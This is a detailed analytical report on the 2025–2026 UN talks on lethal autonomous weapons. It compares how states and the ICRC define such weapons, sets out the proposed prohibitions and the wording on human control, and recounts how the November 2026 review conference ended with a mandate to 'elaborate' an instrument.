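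This second sentence gives some support to Stop Killer Robots' complaint, in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, that the definition appeared to have been watered down. The refusal to adopt a design-purpose test is evidence against it. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had proposed partly fundamental changes at the last minute, but Austria did not specify which paragraphs it meant.

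It is also unclear how much the chair's explanation will count in a later dispute. When he invited comments after giving it, only Türkiye spoke. Its delegate said he would not discuss paragraph 25, but put on record that Türkiye regards the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. Nobody challenged the chair's reading at that meeting, but a government that later objects to it can argue that the group adopted the text, not his explanation.

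### American, Red Cross, Chinese and Russian definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. It does not require lethality or contain the word "identify". The lawyer Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer checking the first would not count as human involvement.

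The directive classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The exception in paragraph 25 is very similar. This doesn't prove that the American delegation proposed it, but the United States can now accept the CCW wording without reclassifying its own homing missiles. However, the American category depends partly on what the weapon's makers intend, while the chair's reading depends on what the weapon can do.

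The ICRC has the widest of the main definitions. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises it as covering weapons that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. The weapon's sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares these with a target profile.

China has offered a far narrower category. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five features:

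- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of the conditions or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what humans expected.

Most readers assume that a weapon must meet all five criteria, in which case the category is probably empty. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills whoever is nearest, so China would give up nothing by banning it. However, China meant the criteria as a test for which weapons to prohibit, and expected rules for the others too. The learning criterion may also matter more as armies put more adaptable software into weapons.

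It is unclear whether China still holds this position. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate briefly welcomed the group's report and mentioned neither category. China had just joined the consensus on a much wider characterisation. But clause C leaves room for later exclusions, so China could return to the five features without contradicting anything it accepted.

Russia's definition is narrow in another way. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it described a LAWS as a fully autonomous unmanned device, *other than a munition*, that carries out missions with no operator involvement. It added that existing drones do not qualify. A loitering munition like the Harpy is both an aircraft and a warhead, so excluding munitions could rule out one of the clearest examples of an autonomous weapon.

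Britain has argued against having any definition, saying it would be "a gift to our adversaries", Computer Weekly reported. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called this an excuse and pointed out that the treaty on biological weapons has no precise definitions. But that treaty can work without precise definitions because it separates weapons from vaccines and research by their purpose. Every autonomous weapon is meant for fighting, so a treaty cannot use purpose to separate the ones that states want to limit from the rest.

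### Five systems compared

The table applies each definition to five kinds of system. The verdicts are readings of the wording, and no government has endorsed them.

| System | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text | US directive | ICRC | China's "unacceptable" category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a supervised system | Yes | No, the crew can stop it |
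| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes, unless people chose the particular radars | Yes | Yes | No, it attacks only radars |
| Drone that homes in after a human picks the target | Probably not | No, if it cannot also pick targets itself | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Targeting software with human approval of each strike | No | No | No | No | No |
| Landmine | Disputed | Disputed | No, the directive exempts mines | Yes, in a rudimentary form | No, it does not learn |

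A wide definition need not lead to strict rules. The US directive counts the ship's gun as autonomous, but it generally exempts such defences from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, provided that they protect crewed ships or bases and fire at objects rather than people.

Once a soldier has laid a landmine, it kills without anyone choosing the victim, and the ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. A simple mine has four of the five features in China's category and falls outside it only because it cannot learn. It is doubtful that such a mine can "identify" and "select" anything, since a pressure plate responds only to weight. But Russia's POM-3 mine uses a seismic sensor that reportedly recognises human footsteps, which is much closer to matching a profile. Mines already have their own treaties, so states could use clause C to exclude them.

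Software that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside all of these definitions, however many targets it proposes in a day. If the approvals become a formality, the machine has in effect selected the targets, but under the definitions each approval still counts as human intervention. States that worry about this would have to address it with rules on how much time and information the person needs.

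Whether a homing drone counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on how precisely a human chose the target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Human operators directed it towards the station, and artificial intelligence then selected the specific object to hit, according to a New York Times investigation described by Outlook India. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise targets visually. They believe the drone was aiming for propane tanks. Ukraine's interpretation of the wreckage calls for some caution because the country is a party to the war.

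If those findings are right, it is unclear whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the definitions. Russia could say that its operators picked the station and the drone only refined the aim, as homing missiles have done for decades. Under the September text, it could add that the tanks at that station were a specific group of targets. The counterargument is that the operators chose only the place, and the software selected which object there to attack, using a stored model of what a tank looks like. This second reading fits the chair's explanation better, unless the operators already had those tanks in mind. Only the operators would know that, so a definition that depends on what they were thinking will be hard to enforce when the evidence is wreckage.

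### Which states gain from which wording

Varella suspects that some supporters of the word "lethal" want to prolong the debate or limit the instrument to very few weapons. She observes that the word's supporters are among the most heavily armed states and their allies. Some independent evidence links support for the word to opposition to treaty negotiations. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and Varella lists all four as supporters of the word. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the final report.

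But both organisations want a treaty, and interests explain only part of the pattern. Ukraine, Japan and South Korea also supported the word. Each faces a larger or nuclear-armed neighbour and may want drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers, rather than wanting to stall. On the other side, Panama and El Salvador would give up almost nothing under a wide definition, since neither is likely to build such weapons. But Sweden, Norway and Switzerland also wanted wider wording, although they have substantial arms industries.

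Türkiye exports armed drones and has an evident interest in a narrow reading. In its statement on the last day, it said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities. It also interpreted a later paragraph on human control as allowing autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised.

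A broad definition can also help opponents of a treaty. If it covers guns that have defended ships for more than forty years, a general ban sounds absurd, and a government can point to those guns as proof that autonomy is often lawful and useful. This may be why the United States accepts a broad definition in its own directive while opposing binding rules. Governments have less reason to dispute the definition when the prohibitions are narrower.

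Austria warned in September 2025 that a poor definition, adopted just to reach consensus, could damage the debate "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, president of the November 2026 conference, said the group's work over the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Because paragraph 25 still allows exclusions, any state that objects to how a weapon is classified can ask to exclude it.

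## Which autonomous weapons would be prohibited

Most weapons that fit the September 2026 characterisation would remain legal under every widely supported proposal. The usual two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. As Kmentt describes the version the expert group is considering, the first tier consists of weapons that armies cannot use in accordance with international humanitarian law (IHL). The second sets conditions for the others, such as limits on where and for how long they operate. A drone that attacks anything warm in a crowded city would belong in the first tier, and a naval gun that shoots down missiles over open sea would belong in the second.

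States that agree on little else accept this structure. According to a United Nations transcript, Switzerland told the group on 3 September 2026 that it would judge the draft partly by whether it kept clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others. The United States, which opposes a binding treaty, said it was using much the same test and that the draft did well on it. But agreeing to two tiers commits a government to very little until someone decides which weapons to prohibit. Kmentt writes that a small group of states would rather set no limits at all.

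### The prohibitions in the 2025 and 2026 texts

The GGE on LAWS listed three prohibitions on use in its December 2025 draft. The first prohibits using, "in all circumstances", LAWS that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. Few weapons fit this description. A drone that attacks every moving vehicle is indiscriminate in a town, but an army could use it lawfully against a tank column in an empty desert, so it is not *inherently* indiscriminate.

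The second prohibition, which deals more directly with autonomy, forbids using LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Whether a use is prohibited therefore depends on the time and place as well as the machine. For example, a commander might send a munition to search forty square kilometres for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. She knows what kind of object it will hit, but not whether the radar will be beside a clinic. That uncertainty could make the attack unlawful over a suburb, though it hardly matters over uninhabited hills.

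The third prohibition is on aiming attacks by LAWS at civilians or civilian objects. It concerns the attacker's choice of target, and the same rule already applies to attacks with rifles.

A fourth paragraph went beyond use, saying that states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep the minimum needed for training and countermeasures, but would have to destroy it afterwards. According to another United Nations transcript, Ukraine asked at the last session whether this paragraph was equivalent to "never under any circumstances", the promise in the treaties on chemical weapons and mines. Ukraine wanted the same words if it was, and otherwise thought the group was creating a new standard and needed to work out its limits.

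The group did neither, because the chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September. He said some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers. The September text would not stop a state from building, storing and selling a weapon that it may never lawfully fire. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, though narrow, does forbid transfers.

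France told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report contained "clear prohibitions", so the other prohibitions survived in some form. But the group deleted or narrowed several provisions, as Human Rights Watch complained. The table shows the main changes.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|
| States shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Deleted |
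| States must take the prohibitions and other measures into account in design, development and use | References to design and development deleted |
| Use must comply with "international law, in particular IHL" | Narrowed to the law that applies in armed conflict |
| States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference to ethics deleted |
| IHL applies "regardless of the technology used" | Reference to technology deleted |
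| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed | "Control and human judgment" are needed, and people may exercise control directly or indirectly |

Human Rights Watch also lists "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" among the words lost from the final report. None of them appeared in the December draft. The chair added them during 2026, and Mexico and Peru welcomed them. Britain objected to "traceable" because engineers use it to mean reconstructing how software reached a result, not finding the person responsible. On this point, the final report is weaker than the drafts just before it, but not clearly weaker than the December draft.

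The report may also narrow the law less than Human Rights Watch suggests. Human Rights Watch says the report now covers only international humanitarian law, but the chair described the relevant standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had earlier understood a similar American phrase to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. Neither reading covers police or border guards in peacetime.

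### Do the bans add anything to existing law?

Israel told the group that current IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. If they are right, the bans would only repeat armies' existing legal obligations.

The objection is largely correct about the first and third prohibitions. Nobody thinks that having a computer do the aiming makes it lawful to use an inherently indiscriminate weapon or target civilians. The second prohibition is also close to an existing rule. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The December draft adds that the attacker must be able to *anticipate* the effects, though one can argue that the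 existing rule already implies this, because an attacker cannot limit effects they cannot foresee.

A new treaty that repeats existing rules can still create new obligations for some states. Türkiye, Israel and the United States do not belong to Additional Protocol I. If they joined a CCW protocol that restated its rules, they would accept as treaty obligations some duties that they now accept only as custom, or not at all. Türkiye evidently saw this, because according to a United Nations transcript it said that every "must" in the report applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. It named paragraphs 31 and 32, which by their position appear to be the first two prohibitions, and said that accepting them did not mean accepting that they are customary law.

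Supporters of new rules mostly reply that existing law is clear in principle but that states disagree about how it applies to autonomous weapons. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Kmentt argues that clear rules would also help commanders and manufacturers, who otherwise have to guess. The American delegation partly conceded that the law's application is unclear when it asked for more time to elaborate how existing rules apply to LAWS, which would be unnecessary if the answer were obvious.

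The prohibitions settle less than this reply implies. Two lawyers who disagree in good faith about the radar-hunting munition would now have to ask whether its user could anticipate and limit its effects "as required by IHL", which depends on the same law they were disagreeing about. The second prohibition does establish that unpredictability alone can make an attack unlawful, even if by luck no civilian dies, but it does not define how much unpredictability is too much.

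The second tier of the December draft recommended limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. Even these limits are general. As the ICRC pointed out, they set no maximum area or time, so each government would choose its own figures.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a longer list of prohibited weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC again asked states after the November 2026 conference to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict all others. Anews reported that Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

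A ban on unpredictable weapons would overlap with the second prohibition in the CCW text, but it would be stricter if it applied to the weapon itself. A drone that keeps changing its criteria for a target would then be illegal everywhere, even over empty desert. The ban on targeting people has no counterpart in the text. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* reports the campaigners' complaint about this gap, and Kmentt acknowledged the same gap in an earlier draft, which he otherwise praised.

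The December draft came closest to filling this gap by recommending that states restrict LAWS to "military objects", which, read literally, would stop the weapons from aiming at people. During the last session, the ICRC asked the chair to reinstate older, stricter wording that limited them to "military objectives by nature". A tank meets that definition, but a school where soldiers are sleeping is a military objective only because of its use, and the soldiers may have left by the time the weapon arrives. The ICRC based its proposal on this risk of error, so the proposal did not depend on any view about the soldiers' dignity.

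A ban on targeting people would cover a sentry gun that fires at human shapes and a drone that hunts infantry. It would not cover a munition that destroys a tank, even though the crew would die too. This boundary is fairly simple, and Schelling thought enemies find simple boundaries easiest to keep. Oddly, the ban would protect a soldier from autonomous attack while he walks beside his vehicle but not while he rides in it.

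Some of the reasons for the ban are practical. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, and Kmentt fears that armies will neglect this protection if it gets in the way of automation. He also worries that software trained on biased data will misidentify members of some groups more often than others. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations add that it may become harder to hold anyone accountable for unlawful killings. These problems might shrink as the technology and the courts improve, so an absolute ban needs a reason that would still hold if the machines made no mistakes.

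### The dignity argument

The argument from dignity is meant to supply that reason. A soldier aiming at an enemy can see that the enemy is a person, and sometimes holds fire because of it. An autonomous weapon's software only checks whether data about that person match a target profile. If the weapon fires, no human has considered whether this particular person should die. Supporters of the argument conclude that such a killing wrongs the victim, even if he is an enemy combatant whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

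Kmentt writes that targeting individuals in this way risks "dehumanizing the use of force". Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they have neither morality nor mortality.

Critics answer that war has seldom offered its victims this kind of consideration. In a 2016 article on the ethics of robotic warfare, the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out that many soldiers already die in undignified ways. A mortar crew firing over a hill, for example, doesn't see the men it kills. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, also writing in 2016, doubted that an autonomous weapon leaves its victim any worse off than a conventional weapon that does the same damage.

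A supporter can reply that the mortar crew at least decided to fire at that hill at that moment, and could have checked who was on it. The commander who releases a hunting drone decides only that anyone who matches the profile may be killed. This distinguishes the drone from most shelling, but the same objection applies to laying a mine. The ICRC accepts this, since it condemns anti-personnel mines too, but a government that still lays them cannot use the argument consistently.

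The harder objection to the dignity argument is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In some future war, autonomous drones might kill 200 civilians where soldiers with rifles and artillery would kill 300 in the same operations. Someone who rejects the drones for the sake of the enemy soldiers' dignity would have to justify the 100 additional deaths to the victims' families. She may treat the ban as what Nozick called a side constraint, which applies whatever the totals. Otherwise she needs a threshold of additional deaths above which the ban no longer applies, and thresholds are difficult to defend. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes these weapons, concluded in a 2019 article that it was unwise to rest the case on dignity alone.

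The argument is often worded much like Margalit's idea of treating human beings as if they were not human, but the two only partly match. In *The Decent Society* (1996), Margalit held that people humiliate others by treating them as if they were objects or animals, even without believing that they are. Critics of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that the people who deploy the software treat their targets as if they were objects, without having to show that the software itself has an attitude toward anyone.

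However, reducing a person to data is not enough to humiliate them. Hospitals also use computers to reduce patients to heart rates and oxygen levels, and they do so to save them. A general who sends drones against enemy infantry has not necessarily denied their humanity either. He may feed them well when they surrender and negotiate with their government the next day.

Margalit's idea fits better where one side rules the other. If an occupying army surrounds a town with guns that fire automatically at anyone who crosses a line, it manages the inhabitants much as a farmer manages cattle with an electric fence. This is a stronger reason to forbid such guns around a subject population than to forbid all autonomous attacks on soldiers in battle.

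### Three phrases for human control

Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that lack "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats have spent years trying to replace. In a statement to the group, Human Rights Watch (2025) said it had consistently called for meaningful human control and treated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a related idea. But "meaningful" implies that some control is not good enough, while "context-appropriate" lets the required amount vary, so a government can argue that very little is appropriate in its own context.

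Although the December 2025 draft stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, it also did not list weapons that lack it among those it banned.

In 2025 the United States objected even to the weaker phrase, calling it a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It said that states interpreted such phrases differently, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave more room for different readings. It wanted the group to spell out the existing legal requirements instead. Different readings soon emerged, as the United States had predicted.

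In the final session the chair proposed reversing the order, to "control and human judgment". Over an afternoon of debate, which a United Nations transcript records, delegates explained why the order of the words mattered:

- Israel supported the change because "human judgment and control" could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgment earlier, through the design of the system or the planning of the mission.
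- Pakistan objected that "human" now described only the judgment. A reader might conclude that a machine could control itself.
- Norway was "very skeptical" of the reversal and regarded the existing phrase as already a major concession. It was still willing to consider the new order if the rest of the passage made the human role clear.
- Britain welcomed the change, because it regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful.

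Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns, which would have met Pakistan's objection. The chair instead relied on the next sentence, under which human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". Greece said this was enough for it to accept the new order.

States then disagreed about that sentence. The draft under discussion let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. Israel wanted to remove the condition because IHL does not require a human determination for each use. Norway and Pakistan thought the condition was too weak. On their reading, a commander who decided in good faith on Monday that an attack would be lawful would satisfy the rule, even if she could not stop the weapon when a wedding party arrived on Tuesday.

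Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible for an air-defence system with seconds to react, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that the Irish wording required only that someone be able to apply a fresh judgment to the weapon when the law calls for one, not that they control it constantly. Norway's argument is stronger, because the law does not require the impossible. Nobody can reassess a missile interception in three seconds, but there is plenty of time to reassess a drone's six-hour patrol.

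The ICRC offered a way around the disagreement by saying that IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon directly. An army can do that beforehand by limiting the attack's area, duration and number of targets. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC therefore wanted the draft to mention the number of engagements again, so that a drone might need new authorisation after, say, its third strike. An investigator could check such a limit in the mission records.

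Delegates also disagreed about whether such measures were obligatory. Israel and Canada considered them tools to use as circumstances required, while the ICRC considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon. The chair found introductory wording for the list that Norway welcomed as presenting the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan said that if the group could not make them mandatory, it should at least not make them optional.

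The governments that adopted the text described it differently. Human Rights Watch reported that the text "affirms that human control and judgment are required for compliance with international law". Just before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. The following week, according to another United Nations transcript, Russia agreed that human control is important for compliance but said states should decide its "specific forms and methods". The United States praised the passage as a critical advance.

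None of these descriptions clearly contradicts the text. The ambiguity made agreement possible, because a clearer sentence would probably have lost the support of either Israel or Norway. But it also makes the phrase too vague to support a prohibition. If a drone kills people waiting for a bus, its owner can say that engineers exercised indirect control when they designed it two years earlier, and that other governments heard this interpretation and did not rule it out.

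### The military case against new bans

Armies have good reasons to want these weapons, and Blanchard lists the main ones in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Autonomous weapons can react faster and stay out longer than weapons with human operators, they can make up for a shortage of soldiers, and cheap ones are easy to replace. They can also work without a radio link, which matters a great deal in Ukraine, where both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots. Blanchard studies military AI at SIPRI and does not oppose regulation, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate these advantages.

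Jamming is a limited argument against a ban, because a pilot can choose a tank while the link still works and let the drone fly the last kilometre alone. The September characterisation excludes drones that can do only this, so a ban based on it would not cover them. Jamming does count against a rule that forbids drones to look for targets themselves, because the tank may have moved before the drone arrives.

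Russia goes further and claims that LAWS can significantly reduce the harm war does, so that a ban would result in more deaths. It gave no figures at the preparatory meeting. The United States made a more detailed case in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. The paper described munitions that disable themselves, software that estimates civilian harm more accurately, and machines that reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence. Most of these benefits do not require a weapon to choose its own human targets, and some of the examples are not autonomous weapons.

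Defenders of autonomy also point to how badly people behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property without need. A machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, but it also will not refuse an order to massacre a village, as some soldiers have done. And an accurately guided missile can still hit a bus that was wrongly identified as a target. Blanchard thinks the technology alone is unlikely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a complex battlefield. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-directed attacks in similar conditions. None of the governments making the claim offered such a comparison in these debates.

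Deterrence is a more persuasive argument for a small country next to a large one. If the small country can fill a border zone with cheap drones that need few operators, an invader would lose more. Finland and Poland now make a similar argument about mines. India asked the other delegations to remember that states "inhabit different security realities". But the invader can buy the same drones, and Kmentt argues that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could increasingly reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless they are prohibited.

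Many governments also fear that rivals will ignore whatever they sign. Kmentt replies that the military value of weapons beyond human control is doubtful, and that armed forces have had more than ten years to make their interests heard in the CCW. The reply is strong for the prohibitions in the September text, because they cover only weapons, or uses of them, that IHL already forbids. An army that obeys the law therefore gives up nothing by accepting them, whatever its enemy does.

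The claim that the weapons are already illegal is much less convincing for the ban on targeting people. A drone that finds infantry in a trench, in a place with no civilians, may be both lawful under present rules and very useful. A state that gave up such drones could still have its own infantry attacked by an enemy's. The five governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty faced a similar choice and decided that keeping their promise had become too dangerous. Supporters of the wider ban therefore have to persuade governments to accept a real military disadvantage.

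## How the limits fared in the 2026 negotiations

By 2026 most governments were ready to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding ones. Because the CCW decides by consensus, these opponents could block proposals by withholding agreement. Their ability to do so shaped both the expert group's September report and the November decision about what the group should do next.

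### Three years of drafting

The group's 2023 mandate, to develop elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted voluntary guidance work on the same text. The CCW's parties hold review conferences about every five years, and at the previous one, in December 2021, they could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations there.

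From 2024 to 2026 the group met formally for 30 days, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, held many informal consultations between meetings. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by March 2026 more than 70 had done so. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in den Bosch nevertheless said that month that António Guterres's end-of-2026 deadline for a binding instrument would realistically be missed. The deadline was never part of the group's task, and the group was having trouble agreeing even on non-binding elements.

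At the group's last session, which opened on 31 August, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, called for negotiations, and Algeria did the same for the African parties. Ireland later noted that the two statements together represented a majority of the CCW's members, but the report still needed the minority's consent. During the session, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that, according to two diplomatic sources, the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. The Russian mission did not comment, and the American mission did not immediately respond.

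The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, and the meeting ended early the next morning. The following week, the CCW's parties met to prepare for the review conference. Austria complained there of last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but named no country. Its account matches the one Reuters heard, but the two may not be independent, because the Reuters sources could have been Austrian or close to the Austrian delegation. According to a United Nations transcript, Brazil added that the final version no longer properly recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

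Last-minute deletions are predictable when a group needs consensus and faces a deadline. The group's mandate was about to expire, so a delegation that could accept having no report could ask for a cut on the final day. The others then had to accept a weaker report or end three years of work without one. Germany said that after a few nights' rest it considered the result excellent, given "the many ways this process could have been derailed". Mexico, Norway and Cuba regretted what was missing but called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. They had a tactical reason to be generous, because it would have been hard to start treaty negotiations from a report they had dismissed as worthless.

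The report recommended that the parties at the review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide "by consensus" how the group's work would continue. The second recommendation postponed the main dispute to November and kept every state's veto over it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more clearly how governments are divided. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, 163 states voted for it and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. A year earlier the committee had backed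 a similar text by 156 votes to five, with Russia and the United States again opposed. The American position had hardened since 2023, when the United States voted for the first such resolution, although that one mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views.

These resolutions are recommendations and cannot open negotiations in the CCW. A vote for negotiations does not commit a government to a binding result, and some states that vote yes in New York belong to the cautious group in Geneva. *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, put the number of countries behind binding rules in November at around 100. That is well short of 163, though the comparison is rough because the CCW has only 128 parties.

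China has avoided both camps. It abstained in October, and at the September preparatory meeting it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described its stance to The Straits Times as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has little to lose from this position as long as other states are willing to refuse.

### What the next mandate should be

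Nearly every delegation at the preparatory meeting praised the September report, but they disagreed about what it was for. The ICRC repeatedly described the old mandate as finished and argued that states had formulated the elements of an instrument and now had to write the instrument itself. Norway made the same point, recalling that the 2023 mandate asked specifically for elements of an instrument rather than general thoughts about the weapons.

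The argument shows that some instrument should follow, but not that it should be a treaty. Israel reminded the meeting that the group's mandate did not prejudge the nature of the result. That wording had persuaded all sides to join the talks in 2023, and opponents of a treaty could now cite it in reply.

Several governments announced in advance what they would not accept. Brazil said that merely continuing the deliberative mandate was "not an acceptable outcome", and Ireland said that a rollover would "run counter to the needs of the moment". Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate, and suggested that if it carried on as before, it should meet for no more than five days. By contrast, the United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.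 Such detailed work would improve any eventual treaty, but it could also occupy delegates for years without leading to one.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed a mandate to negotiate. According to *Машинальный ответ* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, they wanted the parties to adopt a protocol within a year.

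### The conference of 16–21 November

The review conference stalled on its first morning when Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, as it had at the CCW's annual meeting two years earlier. Without agreement on that point the parties could not adopt an agenda, so the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the talks into informal closed meetings, which took up much of the week. Russia's delegate assured Thöni of Russia's "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

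A draft that the news agency AFP saw late in the week proposed to launch negotiations on a framework protocol. According to AFP's account in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, the protocol would essentially have codified existing law on these weapons and explored ways to implement it. Further rules could have followed "where appropriate". Even the ambitious version on the table was therefore modest and fell far short of the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

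The talks ran past the Friday deadline and ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning. Delegates were still arguing over a few words late on Friday night. Shortly before midnight, a group gathered around the Russian representative for a long discussion, and fifteen delegates later conferred separately.

Thöni announced that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, with the work to take place over the next two years. He told AFP that some countries had refused the verb "negotiate" but eventually accepted "elaborate", according to Jovem Pan's *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*. Anews reported that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

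In diplomacy, "negotiate" implies that the parties intend to reach an agreement, which for many of them means a treaty. "Elaborate" implies less commitment, although in practice 128 states can elaborate a text only by negotiating it. The 2021 conference had already told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Since then, the object of the verb has progressed slowly, from possible measures to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. There has been no progress on the question of legal force, and because the group works by consensus, one state can also block its recommendation on that.

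Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC expressed regret over a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In the same report, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

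All of these people had reasons to describe the result as they did. Nakamitsu and Thöni had invested in the conference, and campaigners need to keep up the pressure for a treaty. Diplomats who spoke anonymously to Reuters had less to gain, and their judgement seems about right. One, from a country that wanted new law, called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". According to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, another said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol remained possible, "and with a short-term mandate".

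The procedural dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the CCW's existing rules. This attracted little notice, but Nakamitsu regretted it at a time of rising civilian casualties.

### Who resisted, and on what grounds

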